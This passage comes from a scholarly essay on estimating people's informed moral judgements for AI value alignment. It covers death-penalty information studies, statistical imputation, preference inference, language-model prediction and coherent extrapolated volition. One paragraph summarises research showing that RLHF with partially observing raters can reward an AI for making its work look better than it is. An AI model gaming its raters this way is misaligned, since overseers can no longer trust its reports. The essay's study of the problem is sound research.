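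The amount of teaching seems to matter. In *Does depth of information matter?*, Harmon, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared 168 students who took a semester-long course on the death penalty, spent one week on it, or were taught nothing about it. Those who took the full course were more likely to gain knowledge and become more opposed to the death penalty. This supports Bohm's complaint about short experiments, but students who choose a whole course on the subject may also be more willing to reconsider their views.

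### Facts for one side only

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether information reduces support for the death penalty, but Kennedy-Kollar also asked whether it could increase support. In autumn 2006 she lectured to 187 students in ten sections of an introductory course at a criminal justice college in New York. She randomly assigned five sections to hear only the case for the death penalty and five to hear only the case against. Both groups heard some of the same facts, presented differently. For example, one group heard that 53 murderers released in 1994 were rearrested for another homicide within three years, and the other heard that this was 1.2% of those released.

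Before and after the lectures, students rated their agreement with seven statements about using the death penalty, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Kennedy-Kollar counted students who averaged at least 2.5 beforehand as supporters, and the rest as opponents.

| Students | Lecture they heard | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 supporters | For | 2.83 | 2.82 |
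| 23 supporters | Against | 2.99 | 2.90 |
| 62 opponents | For | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| 69 opponents | Against | 1.95 | 2.08 |

In Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery's *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (2010), opponents of the death penalty became less opposed whichever lecture they heard, while the changes among supporters were small enough to be due to chance. This is not polarisation, which would have made opponents more opposed. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery concluded that the data support the opposite of what Marshall predicted.

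That conclusion is too strong. Several of the seven statements were about unusual uses of the death penalty, such as executing minors, rapists or people with a mental illness. A student who agreed with executing murderers but disagreed with the other six statements would average about 2.1 and count as an opponent. About 70% of the students counted as opponents, at a time when 67% of Americans polled by Gallup favoured the death penalty for murder. Many of the opponents who softened were probably moderate supporters. Kennedy-Kollar found that the shift came largely from opponents who held retributive beliefs or thought the death penalty useful.

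Sorting students by their first score also creates some movement, because those who happen to score unusually low the first time tend to score higher the second time, even if their opinion hasn't changed. That effect cannot explain why the average for all students also rose, by 0.12 points after the lecture in favour and 0.09 after the lecture against. But no group took the survey twice without hearing a lecture, so the average might have risen anyway.

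The evidence that supporters did not move is also weak. Only 23 of them heard the case against, and their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.22 points to a rise of about 0.03. The two groups heard opposite cases for two and a half hours, yet their average changes differed by only 0.03 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Students, teachers and small numbers

Of the tests described here, only Sarat and Vidmar's sampled the general public. The others used students, often of criminal justice, who may know and care more about the subject than most people do. About 80% of Kennedy-Kollar's students were between 18 and 20, and people of that age may change their opinions more easily than their parents would.

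Teachers may also have influenced the answers. Bohm taught the courses from which he collected his data, and Cochran and Chamlin's students used a textbook he had written. Students can often guess what a teacher thinks and may adjust their answers to fit. The instructor in the 2022 study deliberately hid her own view. Harmon and colleagues suggest that this neutrality may be a key reason why opinions changed so little. If so, some of the larger changes in other studies came from the teaching rather than the facts.

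Bohm's 1988 class, the North Carolina course and the study by Lee and colleagues all used comparison classes and found little effect on overall support, though the 2024 study is an exception. A comparison class is only a partial safeguard, because its students chose a different course. Kennedy-Kollar avoided this problem by using an introductory course that most students had to take and assigning the lectures at random. A better study would combine her random assignment with a group that hears no lecture, and would follow people for several years.

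Most of the studies also had fewer than 200 participants in total, far too few to detect a drop of about five points in support. A non-significant result in a class of 70 doesn't show that information has no effect.

Marshall's defenders can also say that nobody in these experiments was fully informed. Cox tested various types of information on 362 undergraduates in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, and later acknowledged that participants in such research probably fall short of Marshall's standard. Even after a semester, the students in the 2022 study got more than a third of the knowledge questions wrong. But if too little information can explain any failure, no experiment could count against Marshall. A designer who wants to test a correction should therefore list beforehand the facts that participants must know to count as informed, and check that they have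 learned them.

### What the unmoved retributivists show

Thomas argued in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty* that public support for the death penalty rests on the beliefs that some crimes deserve death, whether or not an execution does any good, and that executions deter. Evidence about murder rates bears on deterrence but not on what murderers deserve. Retributive supporters who keep their opinion after reading such evidence may therefore be reasoning well.

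They may even accept the evidence without appearing to change. Suppose that two people both believe that executions deter, and that this adds 1.5 to each one's support. Carol also thinks that murderers deserve death, which adds 2.0, while David has a slight moral objection, which subtracts 0.5. Both then learn that executions do not deter, and both believe it. Under the logistic rule, with these invented numbers, their chances of supporting the death penalty change as follows:

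- Carol: from 97% (a total of 3.5) to 88% (2.0)
- David: from 73% (1.0) to 38% (−0.5)

Carol and David have given up the same belief, but a survey whose only question is whether they support the death penalty will usually record a change only in David.

Someone who refuses to believe the evidence will also give the same answer before and after seeing it. If retributive values explain why supporters resist, supporters without those values should be easier to persuade. The findings on this are mixed. Bohm, Clark and Aveni found roughly the expected pattern, but Lee and colleagues found that supporters who scored low on retribution did not change their minds either. Cochran and Chamlin found that retributive students were no more resistant than anyone else.

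Asking people what they believe after they have seen the evidence would help to distinguish between the two explanations. In a 1990 study of his 1985 class, Bohm and his colleagues found that students came to worry more about race, cost and wrongful convictions, but did not change their view of deterrence. The researchers concluded that people's stated reasons are mostly rationalisations of an emotional position. That may be true of some students, but the course presented arguments on both sides of the deterrence question, so a student could also have considered them fairly and kept the same view.

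Information about wrongful convictions is relevant by retributive supporters' own standards, because someone who wants murderers to get what they deserve has a strong reason to care whether the person being executed is guilty. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2000–01), in *Executing the Innocent*, asked whether such information could move retributivists when other evidence had not. They found that support fell among people at every level of initial support, many of them probably retributivists. In a related study, Lambert and Clarke (2001) found that information about innocence reduced support but information about deterrence did not.

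This suggests that some people ignore evidence about deterrence because it is irrelevant to their values, not because they ignore evidence in general. It isn't conclusive, since the 2022 study found no link between knowing about wrongful convictions and opposing the death penalty. Harmon and her colleagues thought their students might regard such mistakes as unavoidable, or trust DNA testing to prevent them.

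Marshall was probably wrong to expect few people to hold retributive views, since most death penalty supporters in Kennedy-Kollar's study gave retributive reasons. If there are many retributivists and, as he claimed, facts do not move them, an informed majority may well keep the death penalty, contrary to his prediction. In *Gregg* he argued that killing people because they deserve it denies their dignity. This is an argument about values, which information about deterrence or cost could not replace.

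## Estimating informed judgements without informing anyone

Informing people takes time, and they can still get many of the facts wrong even after a semester-long course. A designer who needs informed judgements about thousands of cases may prefer to estimate them. The designer could compare people who know the facts with people who don't, work out what someone believed when they made a choice, or ask a language model. A more ambitious proposal is to leave the whole question to a future AI far more capable than any human.

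None of this requires anyone to learn anything. That saves effort, but it also means that nobody who has considered the facts is available to check the estimate.

### Statistical imputation

Some people already know the relevant facts. Statistical imputation uses their answers to estimate what similar but uninformed people would say. Political scientists developed it for elections and opinion polls. It needs a survey that records each person's opinion, their score on a knowledge test, and traits such as age, income, religion and party. The steps are as follows:

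1. Fit a regression that predicts a person's opinion from their knowledge and traits.
2. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leave their traits as they are, and predict their opinions again.
3. Average the new predictions and compare the result with the original survey.

The method doesn't simply give everyone the views of the best-informed people. As Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains, it compares more and less informed people who share a profile. With two groups, the regression is

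support = a + b·K + c·G + d·(K × G),

where K is 1 for an informed person and 0 for anyone else, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The last term, called an interaction, allows knowledge to have a different effect in each group.

Suppose survey respondents judge whether past drinking should count against a kidney patient, and "informed" means knowing how drinkers' transplants turn out. Groups X and Y are the same size, and all the numbers are invented.

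| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are informed | 30% | 60% |
| Support among the informed | 40% | 50% |
| Support among the rest | 70% | 60% |
| Raw support in the whole group | 61% | 54% |
| Imputed support | 40% | 50% |

Raw support across both groups is 57.5%, and imputed support is 45%. A majority for counting drinking has become a majority against it.

In percentage points, the regression has a = 70, b = −30, c = −10 and d = 20. If the designer leaves out the interaction and fits the rest by least squares, knowledge appears to lower support by about 19 points in both groups. The overall estimate is then about 47%, close to the full model's answer. But the group estimates are about 47% for X and 46% for Y, when they should be 40% and 50%. This error would matter to a designer who wanted to represent each group.

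A simpler approach is to count only the informed people's answers, which gives 46.7% here. But two thirds of the informed people belong to Y, so Y counts twice as much as X. Scott Althaus, the political scientist who did most to develop imputation, objected for this reason to filtering out uninformed respondents. The people removed come mainly from certain groups, and those who remain may not share their needs and values.

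### What the published estimates show

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. He concluded that low and unevenly spread knowledge often makes surveys misrepresent what the public wants. In 1996, Larry Bartels had published a similar analysis of presidential elections, estimating that sitting presidents did about five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

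Ahlstrom-Vij reports further results from Althaus's 2003 book. Support for a policy differed by an average of 6.5 points between the survey and the simulation. Individual changes averaged 12.8 points, but some cancelled out, so total support moved less. The simulated public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on moral issues, which counts against the expectation that information makes everyone more liberal.

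Ahlstrom-Vij also tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that asked six knowledge questions. Of the respondents, 49.4% supported remaining, and the method estimated that 54.5% would have done so had they been informed. In the referendum, 48.1% voted to remain, so a shift of that size could have changed the result.

But nobody in these studies learned anything between the first figure and the second. The shift is predicted from differences between people, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on why those people differ.

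### Why informed people may differ anyway

People who know more about politics often differ in other ways from people who know less, which can make comparisons between them misleading. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, give the example of statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because it is mostly people at high risk who start taking them. Comparing the two groups could make a helpful drug look harmful.

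Ingham and Wiens direct this argument at proposals to let only knowledgeable people vote, but it also applies to imputation. In one of their examples, a person has wealthy friends who admire political knowledge. The friends give this person a reason to learn about the candidates, and they also influence the person's moral beliefs. If we compared this person with less informed people, we would mistake the friends' influence for an effect of knowledge.

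In the kidney survey, many of those who know the success rates may be nurses, or may have a relative who recovered from alcoholism. If they are more forgiving of drinkers for that reason, telling everyone else the success rates will not make everyone else equally forgiving. Suppose that half of the gap between informed and uninformed people in each group comes from traits of this kind. Learning the facts would then lower support among the uninformed from 70% to 55% in X, and from 60% to 55% in Y:

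- group X: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 55% = 50.5%
- group Y: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 55% = 52%

The overall estimate is 51.25%, so the majority does not change sides. More generally, if f is the share of each gap that knowledge causes, informed support is 57.5 − 12.5f. The majority changes sides only if f is more than 0.6, and f cannot be determined from the survey.

An experiment could test whether a correction for the whole population is real. Researchers could tell the success rates to a randomly chosen half of a sample of uninformed people in group X. About 160 people in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 55%. This means recruiting a few hundred people and informing half of them after all, but the result would be worth the effort.

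### What stays fixed, and what counts as knowledge

The regression can hold constant any trait the survey recorded. Althaus's models do this for fifteen, including education, income, race, religion and party. But adding more traits doesn't always improve the model. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that if the model holds nothing constant, it gives everyone the same average shift, so we learn little about any particular person, but if it holds all of a person's attitudes constant, it rules out in advance any change that information could make.

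He would therefore leave out authoritarian attitudes, although they predict political opinions well, because being informed may affect whether someone develops them. The kidney survey raises the same question about views on responsibility. Anna might become less strict with drinkers if she learned that alcohol dependence runs partly in families. A model that holds her view of responsibility constant would miss this change, while a model that leaves it out would count the change as an effect of information. The designer has to decide which of Anna's views are values before the computer can estimate what she would think if she were informed and kept those values.

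Detailed profiles also create a practical problem, because a survey may include no well-informed person who matches a given respondent on all fifteen traits. The regression can still produce an estimate, but only on the assumption that the effects of the traits combine in a simple way. For groups with very few informed members, the estimate depends mostly on this assumption, and these are the groups whose estimated judgements differ most from the ones they gave.

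The knowledge tests are another weak point. They typically ask who holds a particular office or which party controls a legislature. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who can answer such questions usually also know many things about politics that matter more, and he cites research in which short tests agreed with interviewers' impressions of how informed people were. He adds that imputation changes the views of high-school dropouts and the poor more than those of graduates and the affluent, as one would expect if the tests measure knowledge. This is weaker support than it seems, because people with low scores are further from the maximum, so imputation will tend to change their views more whatever the test measures.

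Martin Gilens, in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), found that general political knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing the fact at issue. Telling people a specific fact, such as whether crime was rising or falling, changed their opinions in ways that tests of general knowledge did not capture. The effect was greatest among people who already had the most general knowledge. Someone with a perfect score can therefore still be ignorant of the relevant fact, and a "fully informed" opinion imputed from such scores may reflect the same ignorance. To avoid this problem, a survey about kidneys would need to test what respondents know about transplants.

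The political scientist Robert Erikson was also unconvinced by Althaus's results. The blog post *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes him pointing out that the simulated electorate is more opposed to government services yet more willing to be taxed. Someone who knows the size of the national debt could reasonably hold both views. But the combination could also arise because each opinion is estimated separately, so no one has to hold all the simulated opinions at once.

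### Using imputed votes

The philosopher Jason Brennan proposed in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that governments could use imputation to make decisions. Everyone would vote, state which policies they supported, take a short test of political knowledge and report their demographics. Statisticians would then work out what the same population would want if it were better informed. Brennan called this a "simulated oracle" and classed it as epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

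Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends a similar system, rejects that label because nobody loses the vote. He calls it "modelled democracy" and presents it as an idea worth investigating, not one to adopt now. Keeping the vote universal answers the complaint that knowledge tests would exclude poorer citizens, but not the objection that a prediction is no substitute for taking part. Imputation strengthens that objection because it treats each vote as data about people with the same profile. The model predicts a person's informed vote from their profile, so two people who share one receive the same prediction even if they voted for opposite sides.

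This also makes imputation a poor fit for the kidney proposal by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, which gives each participant their own model. A designer could use imputation to estimate how far ignorance affects a group's judgements, but not to work out what Anna in particular would think if she were informed.

Imputation is less troubling when it serves only as advice. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* offers British voters an online tool that estimates how they would have voted if fully informed. A voter who dislikes the estimate can ignore it or find out what better-informed people know.

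### Inferring beliefs and values together

A method that uses Anna's own choices could avoid treating her as a typical member of a group. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Most earlier methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assumed that people choose more or less what is best for them. Evans and his colleagues assumed that people choose what seems best given their beliefs, and inferred those beliefs along with the preferences.

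Let U be a person's utility function and b their beliefs, meaning the probability they give to each way things might be. The value they expect from an option A is E_b[U(A)], the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by b. The probability that they choose A is

P(A | U, b) = exp(α·E_b[U(A)]) / Σ exp(α·E_b[U(A′)]),

where the sum runs over all the options A′, and α measures how reliably the person picks the option they expect to be better. With two options and α = 1, this is the logistic rule. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of values and beliefs:

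P(U, b | choices) ∝ P(choices | U, b) × P(U) × P(b).

The priors P(U) and P(b) express how likely the researcher thought those values and beliefs were before seeing any choices. To estimate an informed judgement, the designer would keep the inferred U, replace b with the facts, and see which option ranks highest.

Evans and his colleagues illustrated the method with someone choosing where to eat. They also allowed for people who give in to temptation despite having planned otherwise. Human participants who were shown the same behaviour gave explanations similar to the model's, including that the person had made a mistake.

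Watching someone act over time can reveal a lot about their beliefs. If a man walks across town to a noodle shop, finds it closed and turns back, he evidently wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. A kidney survey usually records only one click per pair of patients, which reveals much less.

Anna's weight against the drinker is 2.5. In the original example, she believes that drinking lowers the chance of success by 20 points and gives responsibility a weight of 0.5. But she would make the same choices if she knew the true figure, 5 points, and gave responsibility a weight of 2.0. Both explanations predict that she will reject the drinker 92% of the time. She could answer a thousand such questions without making either explanation more likely, so the conclusion would depend entirely on the priors. Her informed weight would be 1.0 under the first explanation and 2.5 under the second.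 A later proof about choices and values confirmed that the difficulty is general.

Survey questions that state both patients' chances of success can help distinguish the two explanations for Anna's earlier answers. Assuming she believes the stated chances, she should reject the drinker 73% of the time if a false belief explains those answers, and 92% of the time if a strict view of responsibility does. Suppose she answers ten such questions and rejects the drinker in seven. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the false belief is now almost nine times as likely as the strict view.

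Researchers can also ask Anna directly what she would choose if drinking lowered success by only 5 points, whether or not she believes it does. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call such questions a real improvement on collecting immediate reactions, but warn that people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. Someone convinced that drinkers' transplants fail may agree to imagine otherwise and still answer from that belief. Kazeev and Phan also object that the method makes accuracy depend on what people would prefer, when it should depend on the facts.

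### When the model of the mistakes is wrong

Joint inference fails mainly when a wrong assumption about someone's beliefs leads to a wrong conclusion about their values. If a designer assumes that Anna knows the true figure, the model attributes the full effect of her medical mistake to the weight she puts on responsibility, which stays at 2.5. If the designer exaggerates her overestimate of the harm and puts her belief at 30 points, the weight on responsibility becomes 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5, which implies that Anna favours people who helped to cause their own illness. Her estimated informed weight is then zero, so the model treats the two patients as equal. The model reproduces her original choices perfectly under either assumption.

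Later researchers tried to rely less on such assumptions. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to learn how people plan, including their systematic errors. This did better than assuming the wrong error. But the network planned less exactly than a hand-written program, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. They concluded that researchers still need to build in some knowledge of how people go wrong.

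*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar model to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters see only part of what an AI has done and have to guess the rest. Training on these raters' scores can reward an AI for making its work look better than it is. If the designer knows exactly what the raters could see and how they filled the gaps, the designer can sometimes work out the raters' values from their scores, except for a constant that doesn't affect the raters' choices. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback the raters give.

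This result is more useful than a general warning that choices can mislead. When designers control what raters see, as they often do in training, they know something about the raters' ignorance and can correct for it. They know much less about the beliefs people bring with them, such as Anna's belief about drinkers.

### Asking a language model

A designer could also describe Anna to a language model, state the true success rate and ask which patient she would choose if she believed that rate. The description might include her earlier answers, her reasons and some facts about her life. The designer would repeat this for other people and cases, and use the model's predictions as training data. Unlike the other methods, this one can handle questions that no survey has covered.

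*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) reviews several projects in which language models predict people's political views. In one, *Generative Social Choice*, GPT-4, long since superseded, predicted how much participants would support statements they had not seen, and wrote new statements designed to win more support. Of the people shown the results, 84% said their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another project trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' preferences, so that the models could stand in for those people in collective decisions.

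These models predict what people think now, and researchers can check the predictions by asking people. Predicting what people would think after learning something is a different task. A model could describe Anna's present view of drinkers perfectly and still be wrong about how learning the success rate would change it, so the 84% figure is no evidence that language models can predict informed judgements.

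Deliberative polls would be a good test because they record people's answers before and after an event. Researchers could give the model each participant's first answers and the briefing, then compare its predictions with the participant's second answers. The model should at least do better than both guessing that nobody changes their mind and guessing that everyone moves by the average amount seen in other participants. In the 2025 poll on AI glasses, the guess that nobody changes would have been off by 18 points on opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record, but by less than 5 points on support for glasses that ask permission first. A model could look accurate on questions like the second without predicting any effect of information.

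The researchers would also need polls whose results were not public when the developers trained the model, because otherwise the model might reproduce the published figures. They would have to check individual predictions as well as averages, since a model can get the average right and still be wrong about which people would change their minds.

The main failure is that the language model's answer may reflect what well-informed people tend to write, or opinions the model acquired during later training, rather than a prediction about Anna. Informed writers differ from everyone else in more than their knowledge, so this is the selection problem again. It is harder to correct here because a designer can see which traits a regression holds constant but has no such list for a language model.

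The predictions may also be too uniform. Dickerson and colleagues collected kidney decisions from language models, and those decisions were too uniform, although the models were giving their own answers rather than predicting other people's, and newer models may vary more. If the predictions were also too uniform, an AI trained on them would treat questions that divide informed people as almost settled.

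Lazar and Manuali would object even if the predictions were accurate. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and should not be automated, and that people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disagreements. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but think the models could help people find information and discuss politics more widely. On that view, a model that predicts Anna will change her mind should show her the success rate and let her answer for herself.

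### Coherent extrapolated volition

Imputation, joint inference and prediction by a language model all need a designer to decide what people should know. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving far more to an AI much more intelligent than people and powerful enough to shape the world's future. Its builders would tell it to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and to act on that, rather than give it a list of moral rules.

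Yudkowsky explains the basic idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Even here it isn't obvious how to help. A friend who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake.

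The AI is supposed to ask what people would want if they

- knew more
- thought faster
- were more the people they wished they were
- had grown up further together.

Only the first of these conditions corrects ignorance. Thinking faster gives people more time to reason, and becoming more like the person one wishes to be changes one's character. Growing up further together adds the influence people would have on one another over a long period. If Anna wishes she were more forgiving, the third condition could reduce the weight she gives to responsibility even if she already has all the facts right. An informed judgement keeps her present values, but her extrapolated volition may not.

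The AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support one another, and hold back where they spread out or conflict. This requirement of agreement makes the volition "coherent". The AI should also extrapolate and interpret these wishes as people would want it to.

The main argument for this is fairness. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky's view that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Another argument is modesty. Every moral theory so far faces serious objections, so building any of them permanently into a very powerful AI would be risky. Programmers in an earlier century would have built in moral views that almost everyone now rejects.

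### Whether the AI can work it out

Baum objects that designers cannot hand over all the moral decisions to the AI, because it needs instructions before it can start. They have to decide whose views count (which he calls standing), how the AI should find out those views (measurement), and how it should combine them (aggregation). Asking the AI to answer these questions by consulting people doesn't help, since someone still has to choose which people it consults and how.

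Yudkowsky chooses to begin with humankind, but Baum points out that this leaves open whom to include. Designers might exclude violent criminals, though ideas about who is unfit to take part have changed greatly over time. They might exclude children, as elections do, but about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Animals and future generations cannot easily be asked. A defender can reply that if people would care about animals once they knew more, the AI will protect animals without giving them a vote. Baum's example of women's suffrage suggests how much this reply depends on the people who already have a say. Women in the United States and elsewhere first won the vote when men voted to give it to them.

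The method of combining views can also decide the outcome. Suppose three people have all the facts, have thought for as long as they like, and give responsibility weights of 0, 0.2 and 2.2. Adding 0.5 for the real medical difference makes their weights against the drinker 0.5, 0.7 and 2.7. The drinker is younger, which is worth 1.0 in his favour. In a vote, he gets the kidney by two to one. If the AI averages the weights instead, the total against him is 1.3, which is more than 1.0, so the other patient gets the kidney. The AI couldn't determine which method is fairer just by knowing more.

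Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should not act where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. This is a sensible precaution for an AI that could remake the world, but it is less helpful to a hospital, which has to give a donated kidney to someone within hours or waste it. How much the AI could do also depends on how far people's extrapolated wishes agree. Carlsmith gives examples in which the same person ends up with different values depending on how they reflect, which suggests that agreement could be limited even within one person.

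Extrapolation might also make people's judgements worse. People sometimes reason their way into accepting terrible acts for the sake of a grand theory, and a strong feeling that the act is wrong may stop them. Thinking faster would give them more time to talk themselves out of that feeling. But such feelings developed in familiar situations, so there is little reason to trust them about something entirely new, such as whether a computer program can suffer. Reflection and instinct can each correct the other, but Yudkowsky's conditions do not specify how much weight to give each.

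People can test an imputed opinion or a language model's prediction by informing a few hundred people and asking them, but nobody can test what humanity would want after growing up further together. Yudkowsky considered having someone inspect the outcome and veto it if it looked terrible, which would guard against disasters but not against less obvious errors. He later wrote that the whole scheme was too complicated for the first AI of this kind.

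Like Yudkowsky, Kazeev and Phan want to aim at something better than people's present preferences. But they object that his standard is still what humanity *would* want, so nobody can apply it without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would instead train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and let it adapt to people's values within those limits. Such an AI could correct Anna's false belief about transplants without a theory of her ideal self. It would not settle how much responsibility should count, because on their account neither side of that disagreement is simply right.

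They also ask researchers to develop "forecasting-grounded value learning", in which an AI learns what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. This keeps Yudkowsky's first condition and drops the other three, which makes the task much smaller. Researchers could check the AI's forecasts by telling some people the consequences and asking what they prefer.

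## How the designer's values enter the correction

Before researchers can inform anyone, someone has to choose which facts to present. The designer, meaning whoever chooses the data, the facts and the method of correction, has to decide what counts as a mistake, even if they only want to repair other people's mistakes.

The invented case of Anna shows how much can depend on such decisions. Her raw weight against the patient who drank is 2.5. Suppose he is also the younger patient, and she counts the age difference as 1.0 in his favour. A model trained on her raw judgements gives him the kidney in 18% of choices. If the designer corrects only her belief about how much his drinking lowers the chance of success, from 20 percentage points to the true 5, her weight against him falls to 1.0. The patients are then level, so almost any other decision the designer makes will determine which of them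 the model favours.

### Editing the features

Designers start making decisions before anyone has judged a case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that editing the features people suggest "can allow bias to creep in". Their list of features separates drinking before diagnosis from drinking after it, and they leave open whether it should matter that drinking caused the illness.

One designer might keep the survey short by using a single feature, "heavy drinking". Another might ask separately whether drinking caused the kidney disease. Both designs are reasonable, but they lead to different decisions about a former drinker whose disease is inherited. Anna's 0.5 for responsibility should not apply to him, because he did not cause his illness. A model with the single feature applies it anyway and scores the two patients equally. A model with separate features subtracts only the 0.5 for his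 lower chance of success, and gives him the kidney in 62% of choices.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would show the edited list to new participants. This should reveal features that people reject or think are missing, but it is less likely to reveal that features were wrongly merged. Someone who thinks that drinking matters will agree that "heavy drinking" belongs on the list, whatever their reason.

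### What counts as an error

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias. A designer can check a belief about transplants against medical records, but can't look up when an emotion becomes excessive. Suppose Anna's father drank, and 0.3 of the 0.5 she gives to responsibility comes from anger at him. A designer who regards the anger as a distortion subtracts it. Anna's weight falls to 0.7, and the drinker gets the kidney in 57% of choices. Another designer could agree with the first on every fact about Anna and still leave the anger in, because he sees anger at reckless behaviour as part of how people hold one another responsible.

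Caution raises the same difficulty. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want researchers to allow for "legitimate aversion to risk and uncertainty" and then correct clear errors in reasoning about probability. If studies of drinkers' transplants disagree, with estimates of the loss ranging from 0 to 10 points and averaging 5, Anna might cautiously judge as if the loss were 10, which would make her weight 1.5. The other patient should usually get the kidney if her caution is legitimate, but the patients are level if it is an error. Better statistics might narrow the range, but the designer could not use them to determine how cautious Anna ought to be.

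### Which facts, and in which words

Even "the chance of success" can refer to more than one fact. Suppose that drinking lowers by 5 percentage points the chance that the new kidney is still working after one year, and by 12 the chance that it is still working after ten. A designer who gives Anna the one-year figure gets a weight of 1.0, and one who gives her the ten-year figure gets 1.7. Giving her both would be fairer, but she would then have to decide how much the later years matter. The designer would still be leaving out other facts, such as how well patients live with the new kidney.

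The designer also has to describe the patient. "An alcoholic", "a patient who had five drinks a day" and "a patient with alcohol use disorder" could all accurately describe the same man. "Alcoholic" may invite blame, while the medical term may suggest an illness he did not choose. Suppose that, compared with stating the number of drinks, "alcoholic" adds 0.2 to Anna's weight and the medical term subtracts 0.2.

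These effects can add up:

| Decision | Stricter designer | More lenient designer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's anger | Keeps it: 0.5 for responsibility | Removes it: 0.2 for responsibility |
| Description | "Alcoholic": + 0.2 | "Alcohol use disorder": − 0.2 |
| Medical fact | Ten-year figure: + 1.2 | One-year figure: + 0.5 |
| Weight against the drinker | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| How often he gets the kidney | 29% | 62% |

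Both designers have told Anna only the truth, and each could defend every decision. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that a dishonest designer can exploit this by choosing whichever defensible method is most likely to produce the result they want. A reviewer who examines the decisions one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Baum also mentions cruder methods, such as asking loaded questions or leaving out answers that the designer dislikes.

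### How far to idealise, and whose views to combine

A designer who wants to do more than correct one belief has to decide where to stop. In his 2020 paper, Baum asks whether people should reflect alone or in groups, how long they should continue, and what to do if their views still contradict one another at the end. Suppose that Anna hears the success rate, then studies moral philosophy and concludes that nobody deserves blame for becoming dependent on alcohol. Her weight falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The designer has to choose between her judgement after hearing the success rate and her judgement after studying philosophy.

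Baum thinks that more reflection can lead to worse moral views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar's careful argument that it is wrong to have children, because bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them. If everyone followed Benatar's conclusion, humanity would die out. Baum thinks common sense does better here than the idealised view, though he grants that nobody knows how typical such cases are. His example will not persuade anyone who finds Benatar's argument sound. A designer who stops people's reflection before it reaches such conclusions is relying on their own moral view.

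The designer then has to combine the corrected views of different people. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plan to survey both the public and medical staff. Suppose that the average corrected weight against the drinker is 1.3 among 900 members of the public and 0.6 among 100 doctors. If every person counts equally, the average is 1.23, which is more than the 1.0 in the drinker's favour for age, so the other patient is ahead. If the two groups count equally, the average is 0.95 and the drinker is just ahead. A designer could reasonably give the doctors a larger say because they have seen what happens to the patients, although counting people equally sounds more democratic.

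Voting can also fail to produce a winner, as in the paradox that Baum takes from the eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet. Suppose that three fully informed people rank three patients as follows:

- Anna: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Carol: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever patient the AI picks, a majority prefers another. More information about the patients will not help unless it changes someone's ranking.

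### Decisions that come before any learning

Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, even if they are uncomfortable making them. Baum objected to coherent extrapolated volition on the grounds that designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views and how to combine them before the AI can start. The objection applies to any AI that takes its values from society, whether or not it idealises them. Even a democratic procedure has to begin with rules that nobody has voted on, a difficulty that Baum, in his 2024 paper, calls the "democratic imposition problem", a term from work by Prasad.

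Baum doubts that each person has one consistent set of moral views. If people did, measuring their views would be fairly easy, because every method would give the same result. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. Economists express this as a discount rate, the percentage by which something loses value for each year people have to wait for it. The studies found rates from −6%, meaning that later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, meaning that they are worth nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from differences in method.

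The designer could try to choose between one-year and ten-year success by finding out how much Anna cares about the later years, but her answer may depend on how the designer asks.

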